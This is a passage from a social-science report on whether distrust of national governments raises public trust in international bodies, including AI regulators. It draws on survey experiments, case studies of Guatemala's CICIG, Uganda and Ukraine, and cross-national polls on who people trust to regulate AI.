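Dellmuth and Tallberg suggest that Britons have heard so much criticism from campaigners that more of it has no effect on them, and that Americans listen to their parties instead.

Messages about the UN, the IMF and the WTO had statistically significant effects more often than messages about the EU and NAFTA. This may be because Europeans and Americans had argued about the EU and NAFTA for years and had already made up their minds. If so, messages about the UN's AI panel should be especially effective, since few people have an opinion of it. But sample size may also explain the difference. About 3,000 people answered the questions on each global organisation, compared with 2,000 for the EU and 800 for NAFTA, and real effects are harder to detect in smaller samples.

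### When people distrust the speaker

Government criticism of an international organisation had a significant effect only on people who identified with a governing party. The more they trusted the government, the more the criticism lowered their confidence in the organisation. Government praise worked about equally well whether or not people trusted the government.

Cueing could produce the same pattern as compensation if people react against leaders they dislike, because a distrusted government's attacks on an international body would then make the government's opponents like the body more. Dellmuth and Tallberg found no sign of this, and opponents of the government mostly ignored its criticism. Likewise, an attack on the AI Office by the Bulgarian government might persuade its own voters without changing the nurse's opinion.

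Party messages follow a similar pattern. In May 2019, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication by Domestic Elites*, tested them on about 2,000 people each in Germany and the United States. One experiment was about NATO funding, and the other was about how many refugees a country should accept under the UN's Refugee Convention. The control group read some facts about the issue. The other groups also read each side's main argument and which party supported it, and some of these groups read that the parties were close together or far apart.

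American Democrats who read that their party supported NATO's funding arrangements gained about 0.9 points of confidence in NATO. A party cue on refugees raised their confidence in the UN by about 0.5 points. Republicans' confidence in NATO fell by about 0.6 points, but only when the text said that the parties were far apart. Their confidence in the UN did not change significantly.

Germans responded less, and not always in line with their party's position. Supporters of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) gained about 0.8 points of confidence in NATO when they read that their party wanted to spend more on defence and that the parties were far apart. The effect disappeared when Dellmuth and Tallberg counted only people who had correctly remembered the parties' positions. CDU/CSU supporters also gained confidence in the UN after reading that their party wanted to accept fewer refugees. The confidence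 of Social Democratic supporters didn't change on either subject.

The texts combined party positions with arguments, so the Democrats may have responded to the argument that NATO keeps the peace rather than to their party's position. But people without a party read the same arguments, and their opinions did not change significantly in either country, which suggests that party loyalty mattered.

In both Germany and the United States, party messages had more effect on people with more confidence in the government. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that people who have lost faith in the government seem to dismiss what parties tell them. Party cues should then have less influence in countries where many people distrust politicians, although Germany and the United States are an imperfect guide to countries where politicians routinely take bribes.

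Where governments are distrusted, civil society groups may be more persuasive. In World Values Survey data from 52 countries between 2010 and 2014, people had more confidence in environmental and women's organisations than in governments or the UN. A Bulgarian patients' association that spoke well of the AI Office might therefore influence a nurse there more than a minister who did the same.

### What people infer from the word "international"

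People can hold a partisan opinion of an organisation that no party has mentioned. Koru and Mutz surveyed the same Americans five times and found that their opinions of international organisations were stable, but that they rarely distinguished between organisations. Support for the four organisations in the study did not fall overall, but Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of them grew further apart.

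Koru and Mutz also invented organisations and described them as either international or national. Republicans thought an invented organisation was more liberal if it was described as international, regardless of what it supposedly did. In *Public opinion and international organizations*, the introduction to a journal issue containing the study, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025) interpret this as evidence that people rely on shortcuts.

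These Republicans were judging the organisation by a label, rather than by their opinion of the government in Washington as the proxy hypothesis would suggest. A Republican who has never heard of the UN's AI panel may already assume that it leans left. American parties have argued about the UN for a long time, so Americans probably infer more about an organisation's politics from the word "international" than Bulgarians or Brazilians do.

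The stability that Koru and Mutz found also raises doubt about whether the effects in the other experiments last. If Americans' opinions of the UN change little from year to year, then a shift of a third of a point after they read one sentence probably fades unless they keep hearing the message.

### How the institution works

The founders of an AI body can choose how it makes decisions, though not what governments say about it. To test which of these choices people care about, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016 (*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, 2019). In three rounds, covering the UN's work on military conflicts, its work on climate change, and the IMF, people read a favourable statement about the organisation and then rated their confidence in it from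 0 to 10. A control group read no statement. The table shows the average effect of each statement across the three rounds.

| What people read | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| The organisation's actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 |
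| All countries have an equal say in its decisions | 0.26 |

Every statement raised confidence. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so most of the differences between the estimates could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is probably real.

The statement at the top is the closest to what compensation requires, since it describes an outside body that improves how a country governs itself. But Dellmuth and colleagues broke the results down by subject and not by how much people trusted their government, so the results don't show whether South Africans who distrusted their government welcomed this statement more than others did or didn't believe it.

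Equal say for all countries had the smallest effect, although the UN's diplomats worked hard to balance rich and poor countries on its AI bodies. The wording may explain some of this, because the statement about military conflicts was untrue. Five countries can veto Security Council resolutions, and people who knew this had good reason to ignore the statement.

The effects varied with the subject. Five of the six statements significantly raised confidence in the IMF. On military conflicts, only the two statements about democracy and open meetings had a significant effect, and on climate change none did. Dellmuth and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people may expect more of an organisation with real power over countries, such as the IMF, or may respond more to news about organisations they know less well.

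Both explanations predict that people would care a good deal about how the AI Office works, because it can fine companies and few people know much about it. Their predictions differ for the UN's AI panel, which is also little known but has no power over anyone. The experiment compared only three subjects, so it cannot separate the two explanations, and the sample for each subject was smaller than in the combined analysis.

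### Who leads it

People also care which countries seem to be in charge. In *China's Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey (2024) ran a survey experiment in Brazil and France and found that Chinese leadership made people see the UN as less legitimate. To their surprise, American leadership did too.

According to Dellmuth and Tallberg's summary of the version that Arias and Hulvey published in 2025, the American effect is weaker than the Chinese one. The Chinese effect appears in both France and Brazil, although Brazilians are friendlier to China. Leading the UN made China look more responsible to the French but not to the Brazilians. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that an organisation's legitimacy suffers when people think a great power has captured it.

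This is awkward for an AI inspection agency, which would need the consent of the United States and China but would lose support elsewhere if either appeared to run it. That might also be true of support among people who distrust their own government. The nurse may want someone other than her ministry to supervise AI without necessarily wanting the United States or China to do it.

### A scandal in the international body

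On 9 December 2022 Belgian police raided addresses in and around Brussels and seized more than half a million euros in cash. They were investigating allegations that members of the European Parliament, including a vice-president, had accepted bribes from Qatari officials. Hegewald and Schraff's survey of France and Germany ran from 29 November to 20 December, so in *Corruption and trust in the European Parliament* they could compare people who answered before the news broke with people who answered after it.

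Trust in the European Parliament was about 0.64 points lower after the news, on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell in both France and Germany, somewhat more in Germany, and the fall did not differ between people with and without a degree. The politicians under suspicion were Greek and Italian, so respondents were not simply reacting to a scandal about their own politicians.

Hegewald and Schraff did not assign people to the two groups at random, and those who answered later were somewhat younger and less educated. They adjusted for this and found that trust had not already been falling before the raids. Another damaging story, about the EU's border agency, broke a day earlier, but far fewer people searched for it online, so the scandal behind the raids is the most likely cause of the fall in trust. Their design cannot show how long the effect lasted.

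This effect is larger than that of any single sentence in the 2019 experiment on institutional design. It is also large compared with the EU's advantage over national governments, which was 0.9 points in the 2026 figures that Euronews analysed. If trust in the EU as a whole fell by 0.64 points, as trust in its parliament did, the EU would lose about 70 per cent of that advantage.

Hegewald and Schraff also describe two earlier cases. De Vries found that Cypriots lost trust in the European Parliament after a 2011 cash-for-influence scandal. Van Elsas and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly around a disputed appointment at the top of the European Commission in 2018. They found that people who knew about the appointment, or saw it in the media, lost trust in EU institutions.

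None of this shows how people in the EU's most corrupt countries react. They may shrug because they expected corruption there too, or they may be more disappointed than the Germans because they expected Brussels to be cleaner than their own capital. For benchmarking, the second reaction would do more damage, since a body that people value for its honesty has little left to offer them once they doubt that honesty. An AI regulator runs a similar risk because it will deal daily with very rich companies.

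### The other side of the comparison

The experiments on design and leadership, like the study of the Qatar scandal, deal only with the international body, but benchmarking also depends on what people think of their own state and of the alternative to that body.

De Vries studied how the alternative to EU membership affects support for the EU. She found that support for membership rose after the Brexit vote, but other events between her surveys in April and August 2016, including a terrorist attack in Nice and a failed coup in Turkey, could have contributed to the rise. She therefore also ran an experiment, in which news about the consequences of Brexit changed people's support for the EU. The EU was the same for all participants, so they must have been judging it partly by the alternative.

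This is good evidence that people compare membership with leaving, but weak evidence about the effect of distrust. A Bulgarian who reads that leaving the EU went badly for Britain has a reason to support membership whether or not she trusts her own government.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about corruption in their own country changes their support for an international body. Such an experiment would be the most direct way to distinguish compensation from congruence.

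Researchers told people in Jakarta and Ukraine how widespread corruption was, which lowered confidence in the government in Jakarta but had no significant effect in Ukraine. These studies examined outcomes such as corruption perceptions and willingness to donate, not support for international organisations. Brosius et al. designed an experiment that varies the questions people answer before they rate their trust in the EU. People who have just answered questions about their national parliament may have it in mind when they judge the EU, or they may simply repeat their previous answer. This kind of experiment can test whether people rely on their opinion of national institutions when they judge the EU, but it gives them no new reason to trust or distrust national institutions.

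The missing experiment would not be especially expensive. Suppose that half the people in a sample read a true report about bribery in their own ministries and the other half read something unrelated. If the report lowered trust in the government by half a point, and the link of 0.39 that Dellmuth and Tallberg estimated in their earlier survey were entirely causal, trust in the international body would fall by about 0.2 points. Hegewald and Schraff's figures imply that answers about trust in the European Parliament have a standard deviation of about 2.6. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

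16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² = 16 × (2.6 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 2,700

The whole experiment would need about 5,400 people, slightly fewer than Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed in 2016. A fall in trust in the body would support the proxy hypothesis, and a rise would support benchmarking.

Finding information that changes anyone's mind is harder. The nurse already believes that her government is corrupt, so one more report of corruption will hardly surprise her. It would surprise people in well-governed countries more, but the theory of compensation is not mainly about them.

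A real scandal might work better than a text. If one broke in Bulgaria during the fieldwork of the European Social Survey, researchers could use Hegewald and Schraff's method to see whether trust in the European Parliament rose or fell. They would learn more if the survey also asked who should regulate AI, because the answers need not move in the same direction as trust.

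## Cases where outsiders took over a task of a distrusted government

A few governments have let outsiders do work that their own officials were doing badly. Guatemala let a UN-backed commission investigate its officials, Uganda relied on foreign donors for much of its public spending, and Ukraine had foreign lawyers help choose its anti-corruption judges. People in these countries can judge an outside body by what it does there, so if distrust of a government leads people to trust international bodies more, the effect should be easier to find among them than in survey answers about the UN.

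### Guatemala's commission against impunity

In December 2006 Guatemala and the UN agreed to set up the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) to pursue illegal armed groups that had links to state officials or enough influence to escape punishment. The treaty, published by the human rights group WOLA as *Agreement between the United Nations and the State of Guatemala* (2006), gave CICIG unusual powers. The UN Secretary-General appointed the commissioner, who hired Guatemalan and foreign investigators. Officials had to hand over documents on request. CICIG could file criminal complaints, join prosecutions alongside state prosecutors, report civil servants by name for disciplinary action, and publish its findings, but Guatemalan judges still decided the cases.

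The most dramatic results in Guatemala came in 2015, when almost 200 officials were arrested for corruption and jailed or charged, many over a scheme to defraud customs. According to the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, prosecutors followed the evidence to President Otto Pérez Molina, who resigned but denied any crime. The Tico Times reported a poll that August in which 88 per cent of people disapproved of his work, up 25 points from three months earlier (*A whopping 88 percent of Guatemalans disapprove of President Otto Pérez Molina’s*, 2015).

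The table gives the percentage of people who trusted CICIG and two national institutions, counting answers of 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale as trust. The figures come from surveys by LAPOP, a polling project at Vanderbilt University, published in LAPOP's *Political Culture of Democracy in Guatemala, 2016/17* and Azpuru's *Primera Aproximación* (2019).

| Year | CICIG | Supreme Court | National police |
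|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 52.1 | 28.7 | 21.4 |
| 2012 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 23.2 |
| 2017 | 70.6 | not asked | 34.3 |
| 2019 | over 50 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

Guatemalans trusted CICIG more than either national institution in every survey that allows a comparison. In the 2017 survey, a quarter of respondents said someone had asked them for a bribe in the past year, and two thirds thought that more than half of politicians, or all of them, were corrupt (Zechmeister and Azpuru 2017, *¿Cuál es la opinión pública en relación a la corrupción, la CICIG*).

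This looks like compensation, but individual Guatemalans showed mild congruence. On LAPOP's trust scale from 0 to 100, CICIG averaged 65.3 among people with no confidence that the courts would punish a robber and 72.4 among those with a lot of confidence. Political parties averaged 26.6 among the whole public. Guatemala therefore resembles the imaginary corrupt country B, where everyone trusts the outside body a good deal, but the most distrustful people trust it a little less than their neighbours do.

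More Guatemalans also trusted national institutions that worked with CICIG, including the public prosecutor's office and the Constitutional Court, in 2017 than in 2012. The share with a lot of confidence that the courts would punish the guilty rose from 14 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2017, although the share with none also rose, from 26 to 32 per cent. Outsiders who work through national institutions may improve those institutions' reputation, which would leave people with less need for a substitute.

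### Popular but closed

Jimmy Morales, who became president in January 2016, turned against CICIG while it and the national prosecutors were investigating donations to his 2015 campaign. On 27 August 2017 he declared its Colombian commissioner, Iván Velásquez, persona non grata. The Constitutional Court quickly suspended the expulsion.

The attack seems to have failed with the public. In CID Gallup's September survey, *Estudio de Opinión Pública* (2017), only 24 per cent agreed with the president's request that CICIG leave the country. Favourable opinions of Velásquez had risen from 23 to 48 per cent since May, while those of Morales had fallen from 53 to 41. CID Gallup attributes the commissioner's gain mainly to more people knowing his name. In the experiments by Dellmuth and Tallberg, opponents of a government mostly ignored its criticism of an international body, whereas Morales's attack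 made Velásquez better known and better liked.

Support looked weaker by early 2019. More than half of Guatemalans still trusted CICIG, compared with 28.7 per cent for Congress and 14.0 per cent for political parties. But when Azpuru's survey asked whether Morales should end its mandate immediately, 46.8 per cent disagreed to some degree and 43.1 per cent agreed. The two polls used different questions, so the exact change in opinion is unknown, but the difference is large enough to suggest that eighteen months of attacks had some effect. A third poll that year found that 72 per cent viewed CICIG favourably, according to Latin America Reports' *Farewell to Guatemala’s anti-corruption commission* (2019), so some people evidently admired its record but still accepted that it should go.

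Morales could close CICIG by declining to renew its treaty, which ran for two years at a time and could continue only if both parties agreed in writing. In 2018 he announced that he would not renew it. In January 2019 he tried to end it early at a news conference. The Express Tribune reported that prominent Guatemalans whom CICIG had accused stood with him there. The UN Secretary-General rejected the move and the Constitutional Court let CICIG carry on, but it closed that September when its term ran out. It had helped to break up 70 criminal networks and win 400 convictions, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

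The United States, CICIG's main donor, had given it almost $45 million and might have pressed Morales to renew it, but chose not to, partly because of intense lobbying in Washington, according to the International Crisis Group (2019). The incoming president, Alejandro Giammattei, also refused to bring CICIG back. Popularity may have helped CICIG survive the attacks of 2017, but the politicians it was investigating controlled its renewal.

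### Who pays for Uganda's schools and power lines

Guatemala had only one CICIG, so nobody can compare it with the same commission under national control. Researchers from American universities made that kind of comparison in Uganda by varying who was paying for a project. Between June and August 2012, they interviewed a nationally representative sample of 3,582 people. Transparency International ranked Uganda 129th of 178 countries for perceived corruption.

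Interviewers told Ugandans about one of two real projects that were about to start, in electricity or education. Several agencies were jointly financing each project, so interviewers could truthfully name any one of them. For each person, interviewers randomly either named a foreign funder, such as the World Bank, the United States or China, or named no funder. The researchers expected people who heard no funder to assume that the government was paying. They did not name the government because Ugandans might be afraid to criticise it.

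The researchers then measured what people did as well as what they said.

| Response | Foreign funder named | No funder named |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly supported the project | 77% | 73.5% |
| Would tell the village leader of their support | 94% | 91% |
| Signed a petition | 80.3% | 76.6% |
| Said they would send a text message of support | 64% | 59% |
| Sent the message (phone owners only) | 4.9% | 2.5% |

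The text message is the most convincing measure because people had to pay for it themselves and send it later in the day, when no interviewer was watching. They knew that Americans were running the study and might have praised foreign aid in an interview out of politeness. Few people sent the message, though, and the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The evidence is stronger when the researchers combine all the responses into one index. If the funder made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4 times in 1,000.

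The preference for foreign funders was probably larger than the table suggests. In a follow-up survey of 460 people, about 37 per cent of those who were not told who the funder was thought it was a foreign donor. If they behaved like the people who were told the funder was foreign, the 3.7-point gap in petition signing comes only from the other 63 per cent, and the true gap is 3.7 / 0.63, or about 6 points.

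Perceived corruption seems to explain the preference. More than three quarters of Ugandans agreed that government leaders took public money for themselves and their friends. Naming a foreign funder clearly raised support among people who saw much corruption, but made no significant difference among the rest. It also clearly raised support among people outside the ruling party, but not among its supporters. However, the group that saw little corruption was much smaller, so a real effect there would have been harder to detect. People who saw more corruption may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers could not assign perceptions of corruption at random.

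Breen and Gillanders found that Africans who paid bribes rated the World Bank lower. This is still compatible with the Ugandan result, because someone can expect little of the World Bank and prefer it to her own ministry. Of the Ugandans asked who could carry out the project most effectively, 31 per cent named a foreign donor and 15 per cent named the national government.

The outsiders offered something people could see, such as a school or a power line, and did not need to accuse anybody. Nobody tested whether they would stay popular if the president attacked them. Their survival did not depend much on popularity, since donors control their own money and can withhold it. Because the money also passes through the hands of officials, Findley, Harris and colleagues (2017) extend the comparison to Uganda's elite in *Who Controls Foreign Aid?*, asking whether donors limit what the elite can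 take.

### Choosing judges in Ukraine

In June 2018 Ukraine's parliament passed a law creating the High Anti-Corruption Court. A few weeks earlier, pollsters had asked 2,019 people who should sit on the commission that would form it, apparently allowing more than one answer. Anti-corruption campaign groups came first with 47.6 per cent, followed by experts from Western countries with 38.3 per cent, the news agency Ukrinform reported in *Poll*. Only 12.8 per cent chose members of parliament, 9.3 per cent the judges' own governing bodies and 5.5 per cent representatives of the president.

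Ukrainians clearly preferred foreigners to their own politicians and judges, but they preferred Ukrainian campaigners to foreigners. Similarly, in France, distrust of national institutions helped local government more than it helped the EU. The Ukrainian poll came before the foreign experts started work, so it measures what people hoped for, not what they thought of the results.

Foreign experts had a limited role in choosing judges for Ukraine's anti-corruption court. Candidates took tests and then faced public interviews, some held jointly by the national judicial commission and the experts' council. The commission picked the winners, a second national body reviewed them, and the president signed the appointments, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's official website. Campaigners worried that the foreigners would have too little influence. Transparency International Ukraine warned that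 the scoring method could let corrupt elites put forward judges they were comfortable with, and asked the commission to give the experts full access to each candidate's data. In a survey of specialists, 60.1 per cent distrusted the commission's selection system, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Most experts don't trust selection of judges system to anti-corruption court* (2018).

Sir Anthony Hooper, the retired English judge who chaired the foreign experts, was much happier when they finished in January 2019. Ukrinform's *Competition to High Anti-Corruption Court* (2019) reports that he congratulated Ukraine on a new and unique way of appointing judges, though he had taken part in the process himself.

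A second competition opened in November 2023 for 25 more posts. *The Commission elected members of the Public Council of International Experts* (2024), published by the High Qualification Commission of Judges of Ukraine, names six new experts, who are judges and prosecutors with experience in countries including Estonia, Canada and the United States. The experts and the commission held 69 interviews and chose 22 candidates. Transparency International Ukraine welcomed the new judges but questioned whether appointing more judges meant appointing good ones, since Ukraine had to fill posts to meet a target in the plan for its EU funding.

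That funding also helps explain why the foreign experts remained. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives (2026), a Ukrainian think tank, traces their role in choosing judges to the country's international commitments and its plans to join the EU, and argues that they increase the confidence of European institutions and partners. Ukrainians' confidence might matter less to whether the experts stay, because a government that removed them would put European money and EU membership at risk. Morales faced no comparable risk once Washington had decided not to object.

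### Which conditions an AI body could meet

Guatemala's experience suggests that people support an outside body when they can see wrongdoing at home, the body names those responsible, and it gets results within a few years. The other two cases fit this only in part, since Ugandans preferred foreign donors who had named no wrongdoers, and Ukrainians wanted foreign experts who had not yet produced results. But in all three countries, people blamed their own officials for failing at a specific task that outsiders were available to do.

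Most people have not seen their own government mishandle advanced AI. A nurse in Bulgaria may think that her ministry rigs tenders, but she has never seen it test a language model badly. The companies that build the most powerful models are mostly foreign, and people in some countries would rather have technology firms in charge of AI than their government. A government could wrong its own citizens if bribery led a ministry to buy faulty hospital software, or if the police used AI against critics. International bodies are least able to help in such cases because they largely leave them to national governments.

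Of the existing AI bodies, only the EU's AI Office can both name a wrongdoer and punish it. Even a large fine would probably mean less to Bulgarians than a trial of ministers who had stolen from them, because a European office would be punishing an American firm and not anyone they had voted for.

Showing results may be the hardest condition to meet. CICIG's most famous case came about eight years after it started work, and in 2012 barely more than a third of Guatemalans trusted it. An AI safety body works largely to prevent accidents, and the public cannot see the accidents it prevents. A serious accident would show people why such a body matters, but they might also blame it for failing to prevent the accident.

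If an AI body did become popular, its survival would still depend on who had the power to close it. Governments will decide the UN Panel's future without a public vote. The AI Office is safer from a hostile national leader because it is based on EU law, and no single government can end that the way Morales ended CICIG by letting its treaty lapse.

### The cases that nobody polled

Researchers know about CICIG's popularity because pollsters chose to ask about it and because CICIG publicised a poll in which 72 per cent of Guatemalans supported its work. An outside commission that most people ignored or disliked would have attracted fewer pollsters and publicised fewer of their results. The known cases therefore exaggerate how often people welcome outsiders.

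The selection problem appears even within Guatemala's record. Trust in CICIG was 37.3 per cent in 2012, 15 points lower than in 2010, and someone studying it then might have used it as an example of outsiders losing the public's trust. LAPOP did not ask about CICIG in 2014, so its surveys cannot show whether trust had already recovered before the arrests of 2015.

Governments also choose whether to let outsiders in. Guatemala had asked for the UN's help in 2003, Ukraine wanted to join the EU, and Uganda needed the money. The cases include no country whose leaders refuse all outside investigators, and people in such countries may be more suspicious of foreigners or more afraid to say they would welcome them. The Ugandan experiment avoids part of this problem, because chance decided which funder people heard about and the researchers would have had a result to report either way. The measured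 preference for outsiders was also smallest there, at a few percentage points.

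## Surveys that ask whom people trust to regulate AI

A few pollsters have asked people directly whom they trust to regulate AI, which provides some evidence that does not depend on general opinions of the EU or the UN. The most useful survey is one that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in 25 countries in early 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) presents the results. Interviewers questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April, by telephone in the nine EU member states surveyed and face to face in countries such as Kenya and Mexico. Another 3,605 adults in the United States answered the question in late March.

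Interviewers asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure. In the median country, 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country, 53 per cent in the EU, 37 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China.

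The question named the respondent's country, not its government, so a Greek respondent may have thought only of ministers, or of universities and courts as well. The polling company Ipsos asked about governments in its 2025 AI Monitor. Its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 54 per cent across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford HAI's 2026 index of AI, gives the same average, with Singapore at 81 per cent, Indonesia at 76 and the United States last at 31.

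The American figure is 13 points lower than the 44 per cent who told Pew they trusted the United States, while the two Indonesian figures are almost the same (76 and 74). Differences in the samples and answer options may explain some of the American gap. But Americans and Greeks may also think better of their countries than of whoever is running them, in which case Pew's question makes people look more satisfied with regulation at home than they are.

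### The trust gap in nine member states

The table shows Pew's figures for the nine EU members beside their scores in Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026). The index combines 13 sources on how experts and businesspeople perceive public-sector corruption, and scores countries from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). The trust gap is trust in the EU minus trust in one's own country.

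| Country | Corruption index | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 80 | 55 | 54 | −1 |
| Netherlands | 78 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Germany | 77 | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| France | 66 | 47 | 47 | 0 |
| Spain | 55 | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| Italy | 53 | 37 | 42 | +5 |
| Poland | 53 | 53 | 44 | −9 |
| Greece | 50 | 22 | 38 | +16 |
| Hungary | 40 | 56 | 56 | 0 |

In the four least corrupt countries, people trusted the EU and their own country equally, to within a point that could easily be sampling error. In three of the other five, people trusted the EU more, as compensation predicts. But people in Hungary, the most corrupt country in the table, trusted the two equally, and people in Poland clearly trusted their own country more. Poland and Italy have the same corruption score, yet their gaps (EU trust minus national trust) differ by 14 points.

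The correlation between the index and the gap is −0.24, so the gap is slightly larger in more corrupt countries. With only nine countries, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant by the usual test. Without Greece the correlation is −0.02, so nearly all of the apparent compensation comes from that country.

The levels of trust fit congruence much more closely. Where more people trust their own country to regulate AI, more people also trust the EU to do so (a correlation of 0.90, or 0.91 without Greece). On average, trust in the EU is 7 points lower where trust in one's own country is 10 points lower. Trust in the EU is also somewhat higher in less corrupt countries, but this correlation (0.56) is not statistically significant.

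Muñoz and colleagues found more trust in the European Parliament in corrupt countries when they compared people with the same opinion of their national institutions. These nine pairs of percentages are not adjusted for that opinion, so the two results may be compatible. Checking this would require individual respondents' answers.

### What Greeks think

Greece is the best place in the table to look for people who want the EU as a substitute for national regulation. Only 22 per cent of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, the lowest share in the 25 countries, and 73 per cent distrusted it. More Greeks, 38 per cent, trusted the EU, but that was the lowest share among the nine EU members, and 58 per cent distrusted the EU.

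Poushter and colleagues do not report how the same people answered both questions, but at least 16 per cent trusted the EU and not Greece, since 38 per cent trusted the EU and only 22 per cent trusted Greece. At least 31 per cent distrusted both, since 73 per cent distrusted Greece and 58 per cent distrusted the EU, which adds up to 131 per cent.

Some 78 per cent of Greeks did not say they trusted their own country to regulate AI, and the totals also limit how many of them can have trusted the EU. The share could reach 38 / 78, or 49 per cent, only if nobody trusted both, which is unrealistic. If 60 per cent of the Greeks who trusted their own country also trusted the EU, for example, the share falls to (38 − 13.2) / 78, or about 32 per cent. So most Greeks without confidence in their own country had none in the EU either, though a substantial minority trusted it.

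Greeks trusted the EU to regulate AI hardly more than they trusted the United States (37 per cent) or China (34 per cent). They may prefer almost any regulator to their own government. Spaniards and Italians trusted the EU more than their own country, but they trusted the United States and China less than their own country, by about 20 points or more in Spain and about 5 in Italy. Their answers are better evidence of confidence in the EU itself, though they trusted it only slightly more than their own country.

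### Smaller gaps than for the EU in general

The gaps on AI are smaller than the gaps in general trust. The general gap averaged +12 points in Italy, +9 in Hungary, +8 in France and −14 in Sweden from 2013 to 2020, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. On AI, the gap is +5 in Italy, 0 in Hungary and France, and −1 in Sweden.

Sweden's change is what benchmarking might predict, since even a well-governed small country could hardly regulate American AI companies alone. The difference may also have nothing to do with AI. The two pollsters worked in different years, and Pew asked about the country rather than its institutions, which may have raised the results for Italy and Hungary.

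Interviewing also finished more than a year before the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so nobody was judging its record as a regulator. In Poland, 61 per cent of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Many people probably answered the question about AI based on their general opinion of the EU.

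### Parties and enthusiasm for AI

Within countries, trust in AI regulators differs widely with people's opinions of political parties. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the 25 countries surveyed, people who supported a governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI. Many people who like right-wing populist parties trusted the EU less, whereas opposition voters who saw it as a substitute for their national government should have trusted it more.

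In Germany, where the Alternative for Germany was in opposition, 43 per cent of people with a favourable view of the party trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 per cent of people with an unfavourable view. For Poland's Law and Justice, also in opposition, the figures were 32 and 51 per cent. In most of the European countries surveyed, people who liked such parties trusted the United States more than other people did. Europeans who distrust their own government can therefore favour a foreign power without favouring an international body.

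Hungary's gap of zero hides a split of this kind. Fidesz, which was in power at the time of the survey, had quarrelled with Brussels for years. Among Hungarians who liked Fidesz, 45 per cent trusted the EU on AI, compared with 65 per cent of those who didn't. This fits the cueing hypothesis, but the figures would look the same if people had chosen Fidesz because they already disliked the EU.

People's feelings about AI may also make their trust in their own country and in other regulators rise and fall together, for reasons that have little to do with government. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it, and they generally trusted the EU, the United States and China more as well. In Greece, 51 per cent of the excited group trusted their own country and 62 per cent trusted the EU, compared with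 16 and 30 per cent of the concerned group.

People who expect AI to turn out well may trust any regulator to manage it, while people who are frightened of it may doubt that anyone can. This resembles the effect of social trust. But the Greek gap in favour of the EU is about the same in both groups, at 11 points among the excited and 14 among the concerned, so it does not depend on enthusiasm for AI. The 11-point gap is uncertain because only a tenth of Greeks were mainly excited.

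### The EU as a foreign regulator

Sixteen of the 25 countries are outside the EU, and people there who rate the EU are judging the competence or good intentions of a foreign power. A Kenyan, for example, has no vote in European elections, and Kenya has not given the EU any power to regulate AI there. She may benefit if a company changes its model everywhere to satisfy the EU, but she cannot choose the EU as her regulator in place of her own ministry.

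The table shows the nine non-members that score below 50 on the corruption index. It gives the percentage of people who trusted each regulator.

| Country | Corruption index | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 26 | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Mexico | 27 | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| Kenya | 30 | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Turkey | 31 | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| Indonesia | 34 | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
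| Brazil | 35 | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Argentina | 36 | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| India | 39 | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| South Africa | 41 | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |

Only Nigerians and Kenyans trusted the EU more than their own country. Nigerians trusted the EU more than Germans did, but they trusted the United States and China even more, so they seem to think well of powerful outsiders in general. Brazilians and Argentines trusted their own countries even less than Nigerians trusted theirs, but they trusted hardly anyone else more. Across all sixteen non-members, the correlation between the corruption index and the trust gap is +0.11, which is close to zero, whereas compensation would make it negative.

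Fear may have influenced some of these answers, since Pew's interviewers met people face to face in countries such as Turkey and India, but ignorance of AI probably had more influence. In India, 35 per cent of people had heard nothing at all about AI and another 19 per cent could not or would not say whether they had. Yet 93 per cent gave an opinion on whether India could regulate it, so at least 47 per cent did so despite apparently not having heard of AI. The 89 per cent who trusted India to regulate AI may largely have been expressing general trust in their country.

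In Kenya, 49 per cent of respondents had heard nothing about AI, but only 23 per cent gave no opinion of the EU as a regulator. At least a quarter therefore rated the EU on AI without having heard of AI. Many of them would presumably also have rated the UN's scientific panel if asked.

### Americans and Chinese

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. One would expect this if people see AI as a contest between the two countries and support their own side.

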